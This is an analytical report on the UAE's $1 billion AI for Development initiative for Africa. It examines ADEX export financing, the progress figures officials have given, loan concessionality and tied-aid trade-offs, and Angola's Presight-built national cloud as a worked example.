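# The UAE's $1 billion commitment to AI projects in Africa

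## What the UAE promised and how much has been used

AI for Development is a $1 billion initiative of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) to finance artificial intelligence projects in developing countries, mainly in Africa. Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, the Crown Prince of Abu Dhabi, announced it at the G20 summit in Johannesburg on 22 November 2025. The Abu Dhabi Exports Office (ADEX) runs the initiative. ADEX is a state lender that finances foreign purchases of Emirati goods and services. Projects under consideration include data centres, government computer systems, and software for schools, clinics and farms.

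On 18 November 2026, an ADEX official told a forum in Abu Dhabi that the office had received inquiries for more than $1 billion, and that over 10 per cent of the money, or roughly $100 million, was being deployed. Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI fund for Africa receives over $1 billion in project inquiries* (2026) quotes her at some length but names no borrower, contract or financed project. As of early December 2026, a year after the commitment, no signed loan under the initiative appears to be public.

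### One pledge, repeated

The UAE, which attended the G20 as a guest and not a member, presented the initiative in Johannesburg. The Crown Prince announced it in his speech, and Saeed Al Hajeri, a minister of state, gave details in a statement. Ghanem's *UAE announces $1 billion initiative to expand AI infrastructure across Africa* reports that Al Hajeri promised African countries access to AI computing power, technical expertise and global partnerships, and described the plan as "practical delivery" and not experimental work. Al Hajeri also put total UAE investment in Africa between 2020 and 2024 at about $118.6 billion, which makes the new pledge less than 1 per cent of that amount.

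Sources differ on what kind of money the $1 billion is. Reuters' *UAE announces $1b AI investment in Africa* (2025) reported the UAE as saying it would "invest" the money, and Semafor's *UAE pledges $1B in AI investment into Africa* (2025) used the same verb. An official release four days after the speech, PR Newswire's *UAE launches $1 billion 'AI for Development' initiative to advance digital infrastructure* (2025), described a plan to "support and finance" projects as part of the UAE's foreign assistance to Africa. In December, The National's *Adex leads joint UAE-Africa initiative leveraging AI to advance development* (2025), a page the newspaper produced with ADEX's parent fund, described the $1 billion as the "projected" first contribution to a Multilateral Innovation Fund. This is a pool in which public money takes on some of the risk to attract other investors.

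An investor shares in the losses if a project fails, while a lender still expects to be repaid. In a February 2026 interview with The Standard, *How UAE's Sh130 billion AI initiative could transform African economies*, the assistant foreign minister Sultan Al Shamsi said the money was "not provided as a traditional loan". By November, ADEX was describing its main tool as buyer's credit, which is a loan to the government of a country buying from an Emirati company.

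The pledge was in the news again in October 2026, under some headlines that could be read as announcing a new commitment. On 7 October Sheikh Shakhboot bin Nahyan Al Nahyan, another minister of state, spoke at Investopia, an Emirati investment conference. Khaleej Times' *UAE pledges deeper Africa partnership with $1-billion AI push, focus on youth* (2026) included a heading saying that the UAE "commits $1 billion to AI development". The text beneath says only that the UAE "has launched" a $1 billion initiative, which is the one from Johannesburg. On 22 October the Kenyan newspaper The Standard again described a UAE-backed initiative of $1 billion (129.8 billion Kenyan shillings), in an article about an award for the campaign that publicised it. Neither article reports new money. An earlier Kenyan opinion piece, *Why Kenya and the UAE Are Betting Big on AI* (Ochieng, 2026), also restated the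 G20 announcement. ADEX likewise measured its progress against a single $1 billion commitment at the November forum.

The initiative's stated geographic scope has widened since the November 2025 release, which called it "dedicated to African countries". The December 2025 page referred to the Global South "beginning with Africa". The National's *Adex and UAE are turning AI ambition into action across borders* (2026), a page made in partnership with ADEX, described a fund for developing countries, "particularly in Africa". The current wording does not reserve the full $1 billion for African projects.

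### The institutions

The Abu Dhabi Fund for Development (ADFD) is the development lender of Abu Dhabi, the emirate that contains the UAE's capital and most of its oil. It lends mainly to governments. In November 2026 Mozambique became its 109th partner country, according to WAM's *ADFD signs first cooperation agreement with Mozambique to advance sustainable development* (2026).

ADEX belongs to ADFD, which launched it in 2019 after consulting South Korea's export-import bank. At the time, the journalist Sarmad Khan described it as an export credit agency that would offer finance and guarantees to public and private buyers overseas, and so help Abu Dhabi increase its non-oil income. Mohamed Saif Al Suwaidi is both director-general of ADFD and chairman of the ADEX committee that oversees export finance. ADEX's primary mandate is therefore to support exports, though the UAE also counts the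 programme it is now running as aid.

The official releases say that the UAE's federal aid agency, called either the UAE Foreign Aid Agency or the UAE Aid Agency in English texts, implements the initiative "in cooperation" with ADEX, but they don't specify each one's role. The Arabic release, ADFD's *Abu Dhabi Exports Office and the UAE aid agency implement the "AI for Development" initiative* (2025), quotes Al Suwaidi as saying that ADEX finances the initiative. The English version of his remarks omits this. If the Arabic is right, the money is export finance and the aid agency is a partner in delivery.

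Almost every account mentions two companies, G42 and Presight. G42 is an Abu Dhabi AI group with interests in data centres, cloud computing and AI models. Presight, its majority-owned, stock-market-listed subsidiary, sells data analysis and AI systems to governments; MEA Tech Watch lists Angola, the Republic of Congo, Tanzania, Zambia and Uganda among its African markets. G42 also has other ties to the lender, ADFD. WAM's *ADFD, Inception sign strategic cooperation agreement to advance Artificial Intelligence capabilities* (2026) reports that in February 2026 ADFD signed an agreement to use AI from Inception, another G42 company, in its own analysis and decision-making. That agreement covers the fund's internal work and commits no money to Africa.

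### Which sectors

Officials have listed the target sectors many times, but the lists rarely match. The table shows six versions, including one from Hammad (2026), in the Arabic report *Abu Dhabi showcases a billion-dollar initiative to support AI in Africa*, published on the morning of the forum.

| When | Where the list appears | Sectors named |
|---|---|---|
| 22 November 2025 | Al Hajeri's statement, in Ghanem | Education, agriculture, healthcare, digital identity, climate adaptation |
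| 26 November 2025 | Official release, in PR Newswire | Education, agriculture, infrastructure |
| 8 December 2025 | Page made with ADFD, in The National | Education, agriculture, digital infrastructure |
| February 2026 | Al Shamsi's interview, in The Standard | Education, health, smart agriculture, government services, fintech |
| 18 November 2026 | Report before the forum, in Hammad | Education, agriculture, energy and environment, healthcare, digital infrastructure |
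| 24 November 2026 | Page made with ADEX, in The National | Healthcare, smart cities, education, energy and environment, public services, agriculture |

Education and agriculture appear in all six lists. Healthcare is missing from two of the early ones, although the head of the aid agency said elsewhere in the November 2025 release that many African countries need it. Digital identity was a separate category at the launch, but by February Al Shamsi was treating identity systems as part of government services. Financial technology appears in only one list. Smart cities appear only in the last list, and Presight already does business in that area.

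Most of these lists open with "such as" or "including", so the differences between them may reflect loose drafting more than a change of policy. Still, the categories now cover nearly any product with AI that a government might buy. An African ministry's purchase of an Emirati health or policing system is therefore not evidence that the $1 billion paid for it.

### Inquiries, and money "being deployed"

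The only progress figures come from Stefaniya Ilina, a senior officer for export and structured finance at ADEX, who spoke on a panel at the November forum. Understanding them requires three lending terms: inquiry (a request for financing), commitment (a signed promise of money) and disbursement (money paid out).

In a hypothetical case, an Emirati company hopes to sell a $50 million data centre to an African ministry and asks ADEX whether it would finance the sale. ADEX now has a $50 million inquiry, which obliges no one to do anything. If the ministry's government later signs a loan agreement, the $50 million becomes a commitment. When ADEX pays the company $10 million for the first stage of building, it has disbursed $10 million, and the remaining $40 million is still only promised. A project can stop at any of these points.

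Ilina's first figure, of more than $1 billion, represents inquiries, the earliest stage, and these came from sellers. Gulf News' *Demand tops $1bn for UAE’s AI for Development initiative in Africa* attributes the demand to "UAE exporters", and Ilina said that exporters had been approaching ADEX for financing capacity in various African countries. An inquiry shows that an exporter sees a possible sale, but not that a government wants the product, has budgeted for it or is willing to borrow. The total may also count some projects twice, since two companies competing for the same contract could each ask for financing. ADEX has not said how it calculates the total.

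African ambassadors attended the forum, according to *Abu Dhabi Exports Office organises the "AI for Development" forum*, an Arabic report by the state news agency, WAM. But the English-language accounts in Khaleej Times, Gulf News and The National identify no speaker from an African government. The closest to a buyer's view came from Emeka Onyia of the African Export-Import Bank (Afreximbank), a trade lender owned largely by African states and institutions, who said the harder problem is often demand, not funding. The headline about demand topping $1 billion doesn't contradict him, because that demand did not come from African buyers.

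It is also not certain when the inquiries passed $1 billion. In the Khaleej Times quotation, they did so "the moment the initiative was announced", which would mean late 2025 and leave no figure for the following year. The National paraphrased the same remark to mean that the total had built up since the announcement.

The second figure is less certain. The National quotes Ilina as saying that "more than 10 per cent of that one billion is being currently deployed". Khaleej Times has "almost more than 10 per cent", which could mean slightly less or slightly more than $100 million. Both versions begin with "I would say", so this was a spoken estimate from a panel, not a figure taken from accounts. "Deployed" is also not one of the three stages, and could mean loans that ADEX has signed, money it has paid to exporters, or money it has set aside for deals still under negotiation. Lenders usually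 pay for large projects in instalments, so actual payments could be far below $100 million if "deployed" means signed loans, and the signed total is probably higher if it means payments.

ADFD usually publicises its deals, which makes the lack of named AI projects more noticeable. On 15 November 2026, three days before the forum, it announced the agreement with Mozambique and valued it at about $500 million, though that deal covers national development priorities in general and the announcement does not mention AI. Zawya's *ADFD signs two agreements to finance Rogun Hydroelectric Power Station in Tajikistan* gives the country, project and amount for two loans from February 2026: 376 million dirhams (about $102 million) for the dam and 32 million dirhams (under $9 million) for social housing in Seychelles. ADEX has publicised loans too. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's page *Abu Dhabi Exports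 Office (ADEX)* lists a headline announcing two agreements, signed together with ADFD, worth 337.9 million dirhams. A fund that publicises a housing loan of under $9 million would have good reason to publicise a first AI loan to an African government. It may be holding announcements back at a borrower's request, or the deals may not yet be signed, and the public evidence does not show which.

### Selection rules and timetable

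The fullest account of how the UAE would choose where to spend came from Al Shamsi in February 2026. There was no fixed list of countries, he told The Standard; the first rollout would go by "readiness, demand and scalability". Early engagement would favour countries with four things:

- political commitment to digital transformation and public-sector reform
- basic digital infrastructure, including telecoms and available data
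- strong local partners, such as ministries, digital agencies and telecom operators
- the potential to serve as a hub for neighbouring countries

In practice, Al Shamsi said, this pointed to large, fast-growing economies and regional gateways in West, East and Southern Africa.

These criteria are sensible for a lender that wants projects finished and loans repaid. But they also steer money towards countries that are already better connected, which works against Al Hajeri's stated aim at the launch that "no country is left behind in the AI age". The criteria apply only to countries. For projects, the December 2025 page in The National says in general terms that financing will give priority to those that fit environmental, social and governance principles, and that each project will combine measurable development outcomes with commercial viability. It gives no indicators or thresholds.

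It is also unclear how projects come to be considered. Al Suwaidi told the forum that "we start with the challenge, not the technology", while according to Ilina, exporters come to ADEX with sales they would like to make. Both may be true of different projects, but when an exporter proposes the project, the first requirement is that an Emirati company has something to sell.

The December 2025 page listed three tasks for the next phase. ADEX and its partners were to settle lists of projects with African governments, find co-investors for the Multilateral Innovation Fund, and in 2026 begin designing the first "Smart Resilient Future Zones", AI-equipped corridors for education and agriculture. The three English-language accounts of the forum mention neither the zones nor the fund. They do report that ADEX wants to work with Afreximbank and insurers, which is some progress towards finding co-investors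 but not yet co-investment. The only longer timetable is in Fidel Post's unsigned article *UAE Commits $1 Billion to African AI Development Amid Continental Tech Surge*, which says that success will be measured over five years by the efficiency of public services and the growth of African AI start-ups. The article attributes this to no official, so it is weak evidence of a deadline.

ADEX does not appear to have published a list of approved projects, an application procedure or a deadline for committing the $1 billion. The closest thing to a project list came from Mansoor Al Mansoori, chief executive of G42 International, who spoke at the forum about his group's work in Angola, Togo, Côte d'Ivoire and Uganda. The Angolan work began in 2021, four years before the initiative. The National reports that the other three projects grew out of the Angolan work's success, but does not say that AI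 for Development paid for any of them.

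## How the loans work

With a buyer's credit, ADEX lends to the African government but pays the Emirati company directly. The government receives a data centre or a software system and owes Abu Dhabi the money.

### From contract to repayment

Stefaniya Ilina, the ADEX officer who gave the initiative's progress figures, also described the procedure at the November 2026 forum. Gulf News' *African nations embrace UAE's AI-backed development strategy* has the fullest account. For an imaginary $50 million data centre, it would go roughly like this:

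1. The Emirati company signs a commercial contract with the buyer, perhaps a ministry or a state telecoms operator. The contract fixes the price, the specification and the delivery dates.
2. The buyer brings in its government, usually through the finance ministry, which can borrow on behalf of the state.
3. ADEX signs a loan agreement with that government.
4. The company delivers the data centre and ADEX pays the company.
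5. The government repays ADEX, with interest, over a number of years.

The overseas buyer is the borrower, but ADEX pays the exporter after delivery, according to *A platform that offers limitless opportunities*, a page from ADGM, Abu Dhabi's financial free zone.

This arrangement moves most of the financial risk away from the exporter. A company that sold on credit would wait years for its money and might never receive all of it. With a buyer's credit, it is paid on delivery and ADEX waits for repayment. The government takes on a fixed obligation, and usually has to repay this kind of loan even if it is unhappy with what the supplier built.

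ADEX has already lent to an African government in this way, though not for AI. Cabral reports in *Abu Dhabi provides $25m to boost capacity* that in December 2022 it signed a loan of 92 million dirhams ($25 million) with Togo to enlarge a solar park. Togo's finance minister signed the agreement, and Amea Power, a Dubai company, was to manage construction and run the plant. The loan was not part of the $1 billion, since it came almost three years before AI for Development.

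Commercial banks also provide buyer's credit, normally backed by an insurer. Etihad Credit Insurance, the UAE's federal export insurer, describes its support for such loans in *Buyer Credit Insurance*. A UAE bank lends to the foreign buyer and pays the exporter, and the insurer covers the bank against commercial and political risks for up to seven years if the borrower is private and 15 if it is a government. ADEX takes the bank's place and lends public money. An ADEX representative said in Zawya's *Abu Dhabi Exports Office participates in GTR MENA conference* that this fills a gap, because banks mostly fund exporters and export credit agencies mostly insure.

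### Insurers and other lenders

Ilina said that when a deal falls outside ADEX's own limits, the office brings in insurers and development lenders to make it "bankable", or safe enough to finance. She did not say what the limits are, but lenders commonly cap the size of a single loan, their total lending to one country and how long borrowers have to repay.

ADEX's capacity has grown quickly. Its 2021 budget was about $200 million, judging by the increase reported in Gulf News' *UAE national export community well positioned for growth in 2021 and beyond*. In 2024 it extended more than 4 billion dirhams (about $1.1 billion) in export finance, according to GTR's *ADEX*, a trade-finance magazine article featuring its executive director, Khalil Al Mansouri. The $1 billion for AI is therefore about as much as ADEX provided for all exports in 2024. A few national data centres could use up much of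 it, which gives ADEX a reason to look for partners.

A co-lender or an insurer can limit how much ADEX risks on a project. Suppose a project costs $150 million and ADEX will risk no more than $100 million on it. A co-lender such as Afreximbank, the African trade bank, could lend the other $50 million. Alternatively, ADEX could lend the full $150 million, and an insurer could agree, for a premium, to cover up to $50 million of any loss.

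Political risk insurance protects the lender, so the African government owes the $150 million whether or not the insurer pays a claim. Under Etihad Credit Insurance's procedure, the bank and the insurer first try to recover the overdue money. The insurer then pays the claim, and the two share whatever they recover afterwards. The borrower may still benefit, because a lender with less to lose can charge a lower interest rate.

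Alastair McLeod of Marsh, an insurance broker, told the forum that cover against expropriation and non-payment can make AI projects easier to finance. Navid Shahidinejad, an underwriter at the insurer MSIG USA, called demand for cover on AI-related projects "insatiable" and said that requests now include telecom towers, fibre and the specialised chips used for AI. But he said African projects remain a small share of the total. Both men's firms earn money from such cover, and Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper, reports that Marsh organised the session. Their remarks are reasonable evidence that insurers will consider African projects, but they do not show that any insurer has covered an ADEX loan for such a project.

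Afreximbank's representative told the forum that AI infrastructure was a priority in the bank's next five-year strategy, but no joint loan with ADEX under AI for Development appears to be public.

ADEX has worked with other lenders before, usually for smaller sums. It opened a $20 million credit line for EBID, the development bank of the West African bloc ECOWAS, and EBID said the line would also make joint financing easier. Financial Afrik reported a $30 million line for the Trade and Development Bank, which serves eastern and southern Africa, so that African buyers could import from the UAE. In both cases ADEX lends to a regional bank, which then deals with the buyers. ADEX also shared a financing deal for commodity exports by the trading company Trafigura with two commercial banks and the federal insurer, according to Etihad Credit Insurance's *ECI, ADEX, FAB, Natixis support Trafigura’s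 exports from the UAE* (2024). The nearest precedent for AI is Angola, where ADEX lent in cooperation with Standard Chartered, according to ADFD's *ADEX signs AED445 million green finance agreements with Angola* (2023).

### Two official accounts of the money

In a February 2026 interview with The Standard, Assistant Foreign Minister Al Shamsi said the money was "not provided as a traditional loan", which is hard to reconcile with ADEX's account of lending directly to governments. Al Shamsi called the money an investment that combined project funding, technical support and training.

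The two statements could both be true if "traditional loan" means cash that a government may spend as it likes. With a buyer's credit, the government instead receives a finished system, often with technical support from the supplier, but it still has to repay the loan. On this reading, Al Shamsi's phrase refers only to the form the loan takes.

Another possibility is that part of the $1 billion is not lent at all. The evidence for this is thin:

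- **Grants.** The UAE counts the initiative as foreign assistance, and its aid agency is a partner. The agency could give grants alongside ADEX's loans, but no official has named a grant, a recipient or an amount.
- **Equity.** Al Shamsi mentioned venture capital and sovereign funds, but as outside money that the initiative hopes to attract. No stake in an African company or data centre has come to light under the initiative.
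- **Training.** Al Shamsi said that the programme would train engineers, researchers and young people. He gave no budget or number of places. Suppliers also often include training in the price of a system, in which case the government borrows to pay for it.

ADEX's descriptions of its products suggest that it will lend the money. In GTR, Al Mansouri lists direct credits to buyers, guarantees for suppliers' credit, revolving credit and insurance. Zawya's *ADEX participates in TXF Middle East & Africa 2025* adds loans to UAE businesses and risk-sharing agreements with other lenders. Neither list includes grants or equity.

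Parts of Al Shamsi's interview are also consistent with this. He described African governments as "anchor clients". Asked how they could be persuaded to put their own resources into AI, he said that technical support and targeted investment would encourage them. ADEX's account deserves more weight, because ADEX makes the loans and its account matches what it has done before. Ilina called buyer's credit the main tool but not the only one, so there may also be a smaller grant or training component, though nobody has yet documented one.

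### How much of a loan is a gift

Loans can still contain an element of aid. A concessional loan has easier terms than the market gives, through a lower rate, a longer term or both, and economists measure the benefit with the grant element. World Bank's *Grant Element Calculations* defines this as the loan's face value minus the present value of all the repayments, as a percentage of the face value:

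Grant element = (face value − present value of repayments) ÷ face value

Present value is what a future payment is worth today. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, $1.05 due in a year is worth $1 now, and the same payment due later is worth less. If a loan's interest rate is below the discount rate, the present value of the repayments is therefore less than the amount borrowed.

A Chinese loan to Togo for a government computer network provides realistic terms for an example. AidData's *China Eximbank provides a $25 million USD loan*, an entry in a database of Chinese development finance, lists 2 per cent interest, a 20-year term and a five-year grace period, during which the borrower pays interest but no principal. The entry does not give a repayment schedule, so the calculations below assume 15 equal yearly instalments of principal after the grace period.

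For the first five years, Togo would pay only interest, at $500,000 a year. From year six it would also repay $1.67 million of principal each year. Its annual payment would be $2.17 million in year six, then fall to $1.70 million in year 20 as the debt shrank. Altogether it would pay $31.5 million, or $6.5 million more than it borrowed.

At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the first payment of $500,000 is worth $476,000 today, and the last, of $1.70 million, is worth about $641,000. All 20 payments together have a present value of $18.1 million. This is $6.9 million less than the $25 million lent, so the grant element is about 27.5 per cent.

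The grant element depends heavily on the interest rate. At 4.5 per cent, the same schedule has a grant element of less than 5 per cent. At the benchmark rate of 5 per cent the grant element is zero, and at higher rates it is negative.

| Interest rate | Discount rate | Total repaid on $25 million | Present value of repayments | Grant element |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | $31.5 million | $18.1 million | 27.5% |
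| 2% | 6% | $31.5 million | $16.4 million | 34.4% |
| 4.5% | 5% | $39.6 million | $23.9 million | 4.6% |

### The 35 per cent threshold and Togo's Chinese loan

The IMF and the World Bank commonly treat a loan as concessional if its grant element is at least 35 per cent. The IMF's *Debt Limits Policy* gives this threshold and the 5 per cent discount rate. Togo's 2 per cent loan would fall well short under the current method. Its interest rate would have to be about 1.2 per cent to reach the threshold on the same repayment schedule.

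The threshold delayed this loan. Togo signed it on 11 November 2010, while under an IMF programme that required at least 35 per cent concessionality on new external borrowing. The IMF's *Togo* (2011) reports that the government then learned the terms "narrowly failed" the test, and postponed ratification until it could renegotiate them. The IMF put the loan at $26 million, or 0.8 per cent of Togo's GDP. The loan came just as Togo was about to receive debt relief that IMF staff expected to cut its external public debt from about 52 per cent of GDP in 2009 to under 15 per cent in 2010.

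A result of 27 per cent would miss the threshold by a wide margin, but the IMF was using different discount rates in 2010. It took them from the commercial interest reference rates that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, publishes for each currency. For loans of 15 years or more it used a ten-year average, according to *LOAN CONCESSIONALITY*, a page from the West African Development Bank (BOAD). The IMF and the World Bank replaced this system with the single 5 per cent rate in October 2013. At a discount rate of 6 per cent, the example loan's grant element rises to 34.4 per cent, and a rate of about 6.1 per cent takes it past the threshold.

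Those figures only illustrate how sensitive the test is. The IMF report does not give the exact rate applied to the loan, and AidData records the terms Togo eventually ratified, which may be better than those it signed in 2010. AidData lists a grant element of 48.97 per cent, using an OECD method that discounts future payments more heavily. The grant element of the same loan can therefore be nearly half or barely a quarter, depending on the discount rate.

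A loan that misses the threshold may still go ahead. In the same report, IMF staff discussed a loan to the Port of Lomé with concessionality of about 25 per cent. They thought the programme might allow this kind of borrowing because the project had an expected return of 19 per cent and the port was financially stable.

The IMF currently limits borrowing only by countries with IMF-supported programmes, and the limits depend on a country's risk of debt distress. A low-income country at low risk usually faces no limit. One at moderate risk normally has a ceiling on the present value of its new external borrowing, so a cheaper loan uses up less of the allowance. A country at high risk or already in distress may not take non-concessional loans, except for important development projects that cannot get concessional finance and for some debt management.

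Many African governments that ADEX might lend to could come under these rules. The IMF and World Bank's *Review of the Bank-Fund Debt Sustainability Framework for Low Income Countries* (2026) found that more than a third of the countries assessed under the framework were at high risk of debt distress in a given year. Of 16 high-risk countries expected to have debt problems within five years, 15 were in IMF programmes. Togo has been in an IMF programme again since March 2024, after what the IMF (2025) called a "rapidly rising public debt burden".

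An exporter or lender cannot easily get round the test by donating equipment. Under reforms that took effect in 2021, the IMF automatically assigns a grant element of zero to financing that mixes a loan with a significant grant in kind, such as free machinery. An ADEX package that included donated servers could therefore still count as non-concessional.

### ADEX's terms

ADEX does not appear to have published an interest rate, repayment period or grace period for any loan under AI for Development. Announcements of its earlier deals usually give little more than the borrower, the amount and the Emirati supplier. EnterpriseAM, a business news service, reported the length of one loan, a five-year revolving credit of $100 million for Egypt to buy wheat from the Emirati firm Al Dahra, but not its interest rate. Egypt can borrow again as it repays a revolving credit, so the $100 million could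 finance about $500 million of wheat. A loan for a data centre could have very different terms.

Togo has borrowed $25 million from China for a computer network and $25 million from ADEX for a solar park. Anyone can estimate the grant element of the Chinese loan from AidData's entry, but the ADEX loan's rate and repayment period don't seem to be available, so nobody outside the deal can do the same for it. Until ADEX or a borrower releases terms, the AI loans could be anything from substantial aid to ordinary export credit.

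### The argument over tied loans

ADEX's buyer's credits are tied loans, because the borrower must spend them on goods or services from the UAE. The usual objection is that suppliers can charge more when the customer has to buy from them. The OECD's *Untying ODA* (July 2026) estimates that tying aid can raise a project's cost by as much as 15 to 30 per cent, and says it can also lower quality. The background to the OECD's *DAC Recommendation on Untying Official Development Assistance* (2001, revised 2026) repeats the estimate and adds that local suppliers get fewer chances to take part.

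These figures cover aid projects in general. They are not evidence that Emirati AI companies overcharge, and they may not apply to software. But a custom-built government platform has no list price, so a ministry without competing bids would struggle to tell whether it was paying too much.

Whether a mark-up leaves the government worse off depends on the loan's terms. With the 2 per cent loan in the example, repayments on a $25 million system have a present value of $18.1 million. An Emirati supplier could therefore charge up to 38 per cent more than a rival before the government would do better to borrow at 5 per cent and buy from the rival. With the 4.5 per cent loan, that limit falls to under 5 per cent, so even the lowest mark-up in the OECD's range would cost the government more than the loan saves.

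The best case for tied lending is that many governments could not borrow elsewhere at 5 per cent, as that comparison assumes. For a government whose alternative was a loan at 9 per cent, ADEX's credit at 4.5 per cent would be worth taking even with a mark-up of about 48 per cent. If nobody else would lend for the project, the government would have to go without it. Mansoor Al Mansoori of G42 made a version of this argument at the forum when he said that ADEX supplies financial capacity and a "long-term horizon", The National reported.

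Cheap credit can also lead a government to buy something it would otherwise have ranked below clinics or roads, and the government still owes the debt if the system doesn't prove useful. The risk is greater when the seller starts the process, as Emirati exporters appear to do when they approach ADEX with possible sales.

Supporters also point to convenience. Ilina said that ADEX offers African countries technology and financing together, so that they can get all the services "at once". A ministry with few procurement staff might well prefer one negotiation to several. Evidence that such packages are faster is harder to find. China's loan to Togo also came with a designated contractor, the Chinese company Huawei, which supplied fibre, equipment and training. Togo announced the loan in July 2010, work began in June 2014, and the network was inaugurated in April 2017. The dispute over concessionality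 explains some of the early delay, but AidData's account does not explain the rest. The completed network was designed to connect 560 buildings through 250 kilometres of fibre.

Other donors also tie their money. Eurodad, a network of campaign groups critical of the practice, calculates in *Exposing Tied Aid* that members of the OECD's aid committee have tied more than 16 per cent of their aid on average since 2012. Formally untying aid doesn't guarantee open competition. In 2019–20, suppliers from the donor's own country still won about half, by value, of the contracts covered by the committee's recommendation on untying aid. The UAE is not a member of the committee, and the recommendation only invites non-members to follow its principles.

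The OECD suggests that a donor that insists on tying can limit the harm by holding a competition among its own companies and requiring the winner to subcontract to local firms or form joint ventures with them. Angola's government also raised the role of local firms when it signed its first agreements with ADEX. Ver Angola's *Angola and Abu Dhabi initial financing agreements* cites a ministry statement that ADEX exists to support Emirati exports, but that the exporters should also develop "local content" in the countries where they work. ADEX does not appear to have published a minimum share for African firms in AI for Development projects, or a requirement that Emirati companies compete for the projects.

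## Angola's national cloud

In April 2026 Angola opened a government data centre and cloud computing system that Presight built with a loan from ADEX. It is the clearest completed example of what AI for Development proposes to finance, because it has the same lender, supplier and kind of loan. The loan was not part of the $1 billion, because ADEX signed it in February 2023, nearly three years before the UAE announced the initiative.

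### From memorandum to opening

The project began with a memorandum of understanding in December 2021. Presight announced it alongside an account of President João Lourenço's visit to the UAE, and described its purpose as a transformation programme for "Digital Angola 2024". 360 Mozambique's news report on the opening, *Angola*, describes the memorandum as an agreement between the two governments that involved Presight and Angola's telecommunications ministry. Such memoranda usually don't commit either side to buying anything, but this one brought in the supplier 14 months before there was a loan.

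The loan was for 330 million dirhams, or about $90 million. ADFD said the loan would pay for an analytical platform, a main data centre, a backup data centre and a national cloud platform. Angola's finance ministry valued the project at $89 million, according to VerAngola, so the loan seems to have covered the whole price. Standard Chartered, a British bank, took part in the financing, but the size of its share does not appear to be public. ADFD called the deal "green finance", though its announcement gives no energy or emissions target for the data centres.

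In September 2023 the federal export insurer, Etihad Credit Insurance (2023), announced that it was backing ADEX's funding for Presight. Its cover protects the lender, not Angola.

INFOSI, the Angolan state institute in charge of the project, originally expected to finish in the first quarter of 2024. *Angolan government invests USD 89 mln in national cloud project* (2023), by the state news agency ANGOP, describes a 15-month schedule, of which two months had passed by mid-February 2023. But the first-stone ceremony only took place on 14 June 2024, after the planned completion date. ANGOP's *Angola reiterates investment for digital transformation* (2024) gives a new target of late 2025.

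The main centre opened about two years behind the original plan. Construction took 22 months instead of the 18 the supplier had promised, so most of the delay came before building started. Neither INFOSI nor Presight appears to have explained the delay publicly. Sources differ by a day on the opening date. Lusa's *Angola* (2026), from the Portuguese news agency, gives Wednesday 29 April. GGPEN's *National Data Center Strengthens Digital Capacity and Resilience in Angola*, a page from the country's space programme office, gives Tuesday 28 April, as do most other accounts.

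| | Plan in February 2023 | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | First quarter of 2024 | Main centre in April 2026, backup centre in August 2026 |
| Price | $89 million | About $89 million reported, no final accounts found |
| Server racks | 204 | 208 |
| Government services | More than 80 | Still to move at the opening, no later count found |
| Cost saving | About 60 per cent | No measurement found |
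| Analytical platform | Included in the loan | No report of it in use |

The number of racks is very close to the plan, but racks are only the cabinets that hold the equipment. Lusa reports a capacity of 13,000 vCPUs, which it describes as virtual servers. A vCPU is a share of a processor, and one virtual server often uses several. The reported capacity averages about 62 vCPUs for each of the 208 racks, fewer than a single modern server can provide. Many of the racks may therefore hold storage or network equipment, or may still be empty. The published specifications do not mention the specialised chips that large AI models need.

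### How a national cloud works

Without a shared cloud, each ministry buys and houses its own servers and pays staff to maintain them. A national cloud puts the servers in one or two central buildings. Software divides each server into several virtual ones, which behave like separate computers. Each ministry gets as many virtual servers as it needs, and the software keeps its data separate from other ministries' data.

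Ministries reach the data centre over a private fibre network. INFOSI's director general, André Pedro, said in TechAfrica News' *Angolan Govt. to Invest $89Million in a National Cloud Project* (2023) that this network would be completely separate from the internet. A government clerk could open a citizen's file during an internet outage, but someone applying for a document from home would still need to be online. If the fibre fails, ministries can connect through the Angolan satellite ANGOSAT-2.

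Suppose the education ministry keeps its exam records on its own servers. To move them to the cloud, INFOSI would set aside virtual servers and storage, and technicians would copy the ministry's software and database onto them. They would then test the copy, switch users over and shut down the old machines. Most of the saving comes at the last step, because until then the state pays for both systems.

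Sharing a national data centre also makes faults more disruptive, because one fault could stop dozens of services at once rather than a single ministry's work. The project therefore included a second site. Benin Web TV's *Luanda remet en service un centre de backup pour les données publiques* reports that the backup centre has 48 racks and about 8.5 petabytes of storage (8.5 million gigabytes), and that it copies data from the main site in real time. The project modernised this older centre, which reopened on 25 August 2026, four months after the main one.

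Real-time copying protects against a fire or power cut at the main site. It is less useful if an attacker or careless employee deletes a database, because the system may promptly delete the copy too. To recover the data, INFOSI would need older copies stored separately, and it is unclear from public accounts whether INFOSI keeps them. Both sites are in Luanda, so a citywide disaster could disable both.

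### Services, savings and the analytical platform

There is no public evidence that the 80 services have moved. At the opening, Lusa and 360 Mozambique described the migration as still to come. INFOSI may have moved some services since, but it does not appear to have published a list or count of those it has moved.

Even a complete move would not make the services work together. Shortly before the opening, Meick Afonso, who heads Angola's institute for administrative modernisation (IMA), said citizens still had to give the same information to different public bodies. allAfrica's *Angola* reports his plan for a platform to let government systems exchange data. Even databases housed in the same building need common formats, matching identity numbers and legal permission to share.

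Angola is paying for that work separately. Pulse Kenya's *Angola at UNGA 81* describes a programme of about $450 million, five times the price of the cloud. Of this, $300 million comes from the World Bank, and the main systems are due in 2027. A government that borrows for a data centre should therefore expect to spend much more before its citizens notice a difference.

In 2023 Pedro forecast the 60 per cent saving, which depended on ministries giving up their own data centres. At the opening, the telecommunications minister, Mário Oliveira, still described lower operating costs as a future benefit, according to Benamara (2026), in *Angola Launches Government Data Center and Cloud to Boost Digital Economy*. Checking the forecast would require the running costs of the old centres, and the government does not appear to have published a total.

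To recover $89 million in ten years, before interest, the state would have to save $8.9 million a year. If that is 60 per cent of the old cost, ministries must have been spending almost $15 million a year on their data centres. That is possible, but Pedro's one published example, 15 million kwanzas a year for e-mail licences, was worth only about $30,000 at the time.

Meanwhile, parts of the government are still buying their own systems:

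- In February 2026 the president authorised an $80 million overhaul of the computer network at the Ministry of Industry and Commerce, according to Novo Jornal's *Ministério da Indústria e Comércio vai requalificar arquitectura tecnológica da rede Informática*. This is nearly as much as the national cloud cost.
- BidsFactory, a site that republishes tender notices, lists a World Bank-funded contract to supply and install a government data centre, with the Ministry of Territorial Administration as the address for bids. The deadline was 18 June 2026, seven weeks after the national cloud opened.
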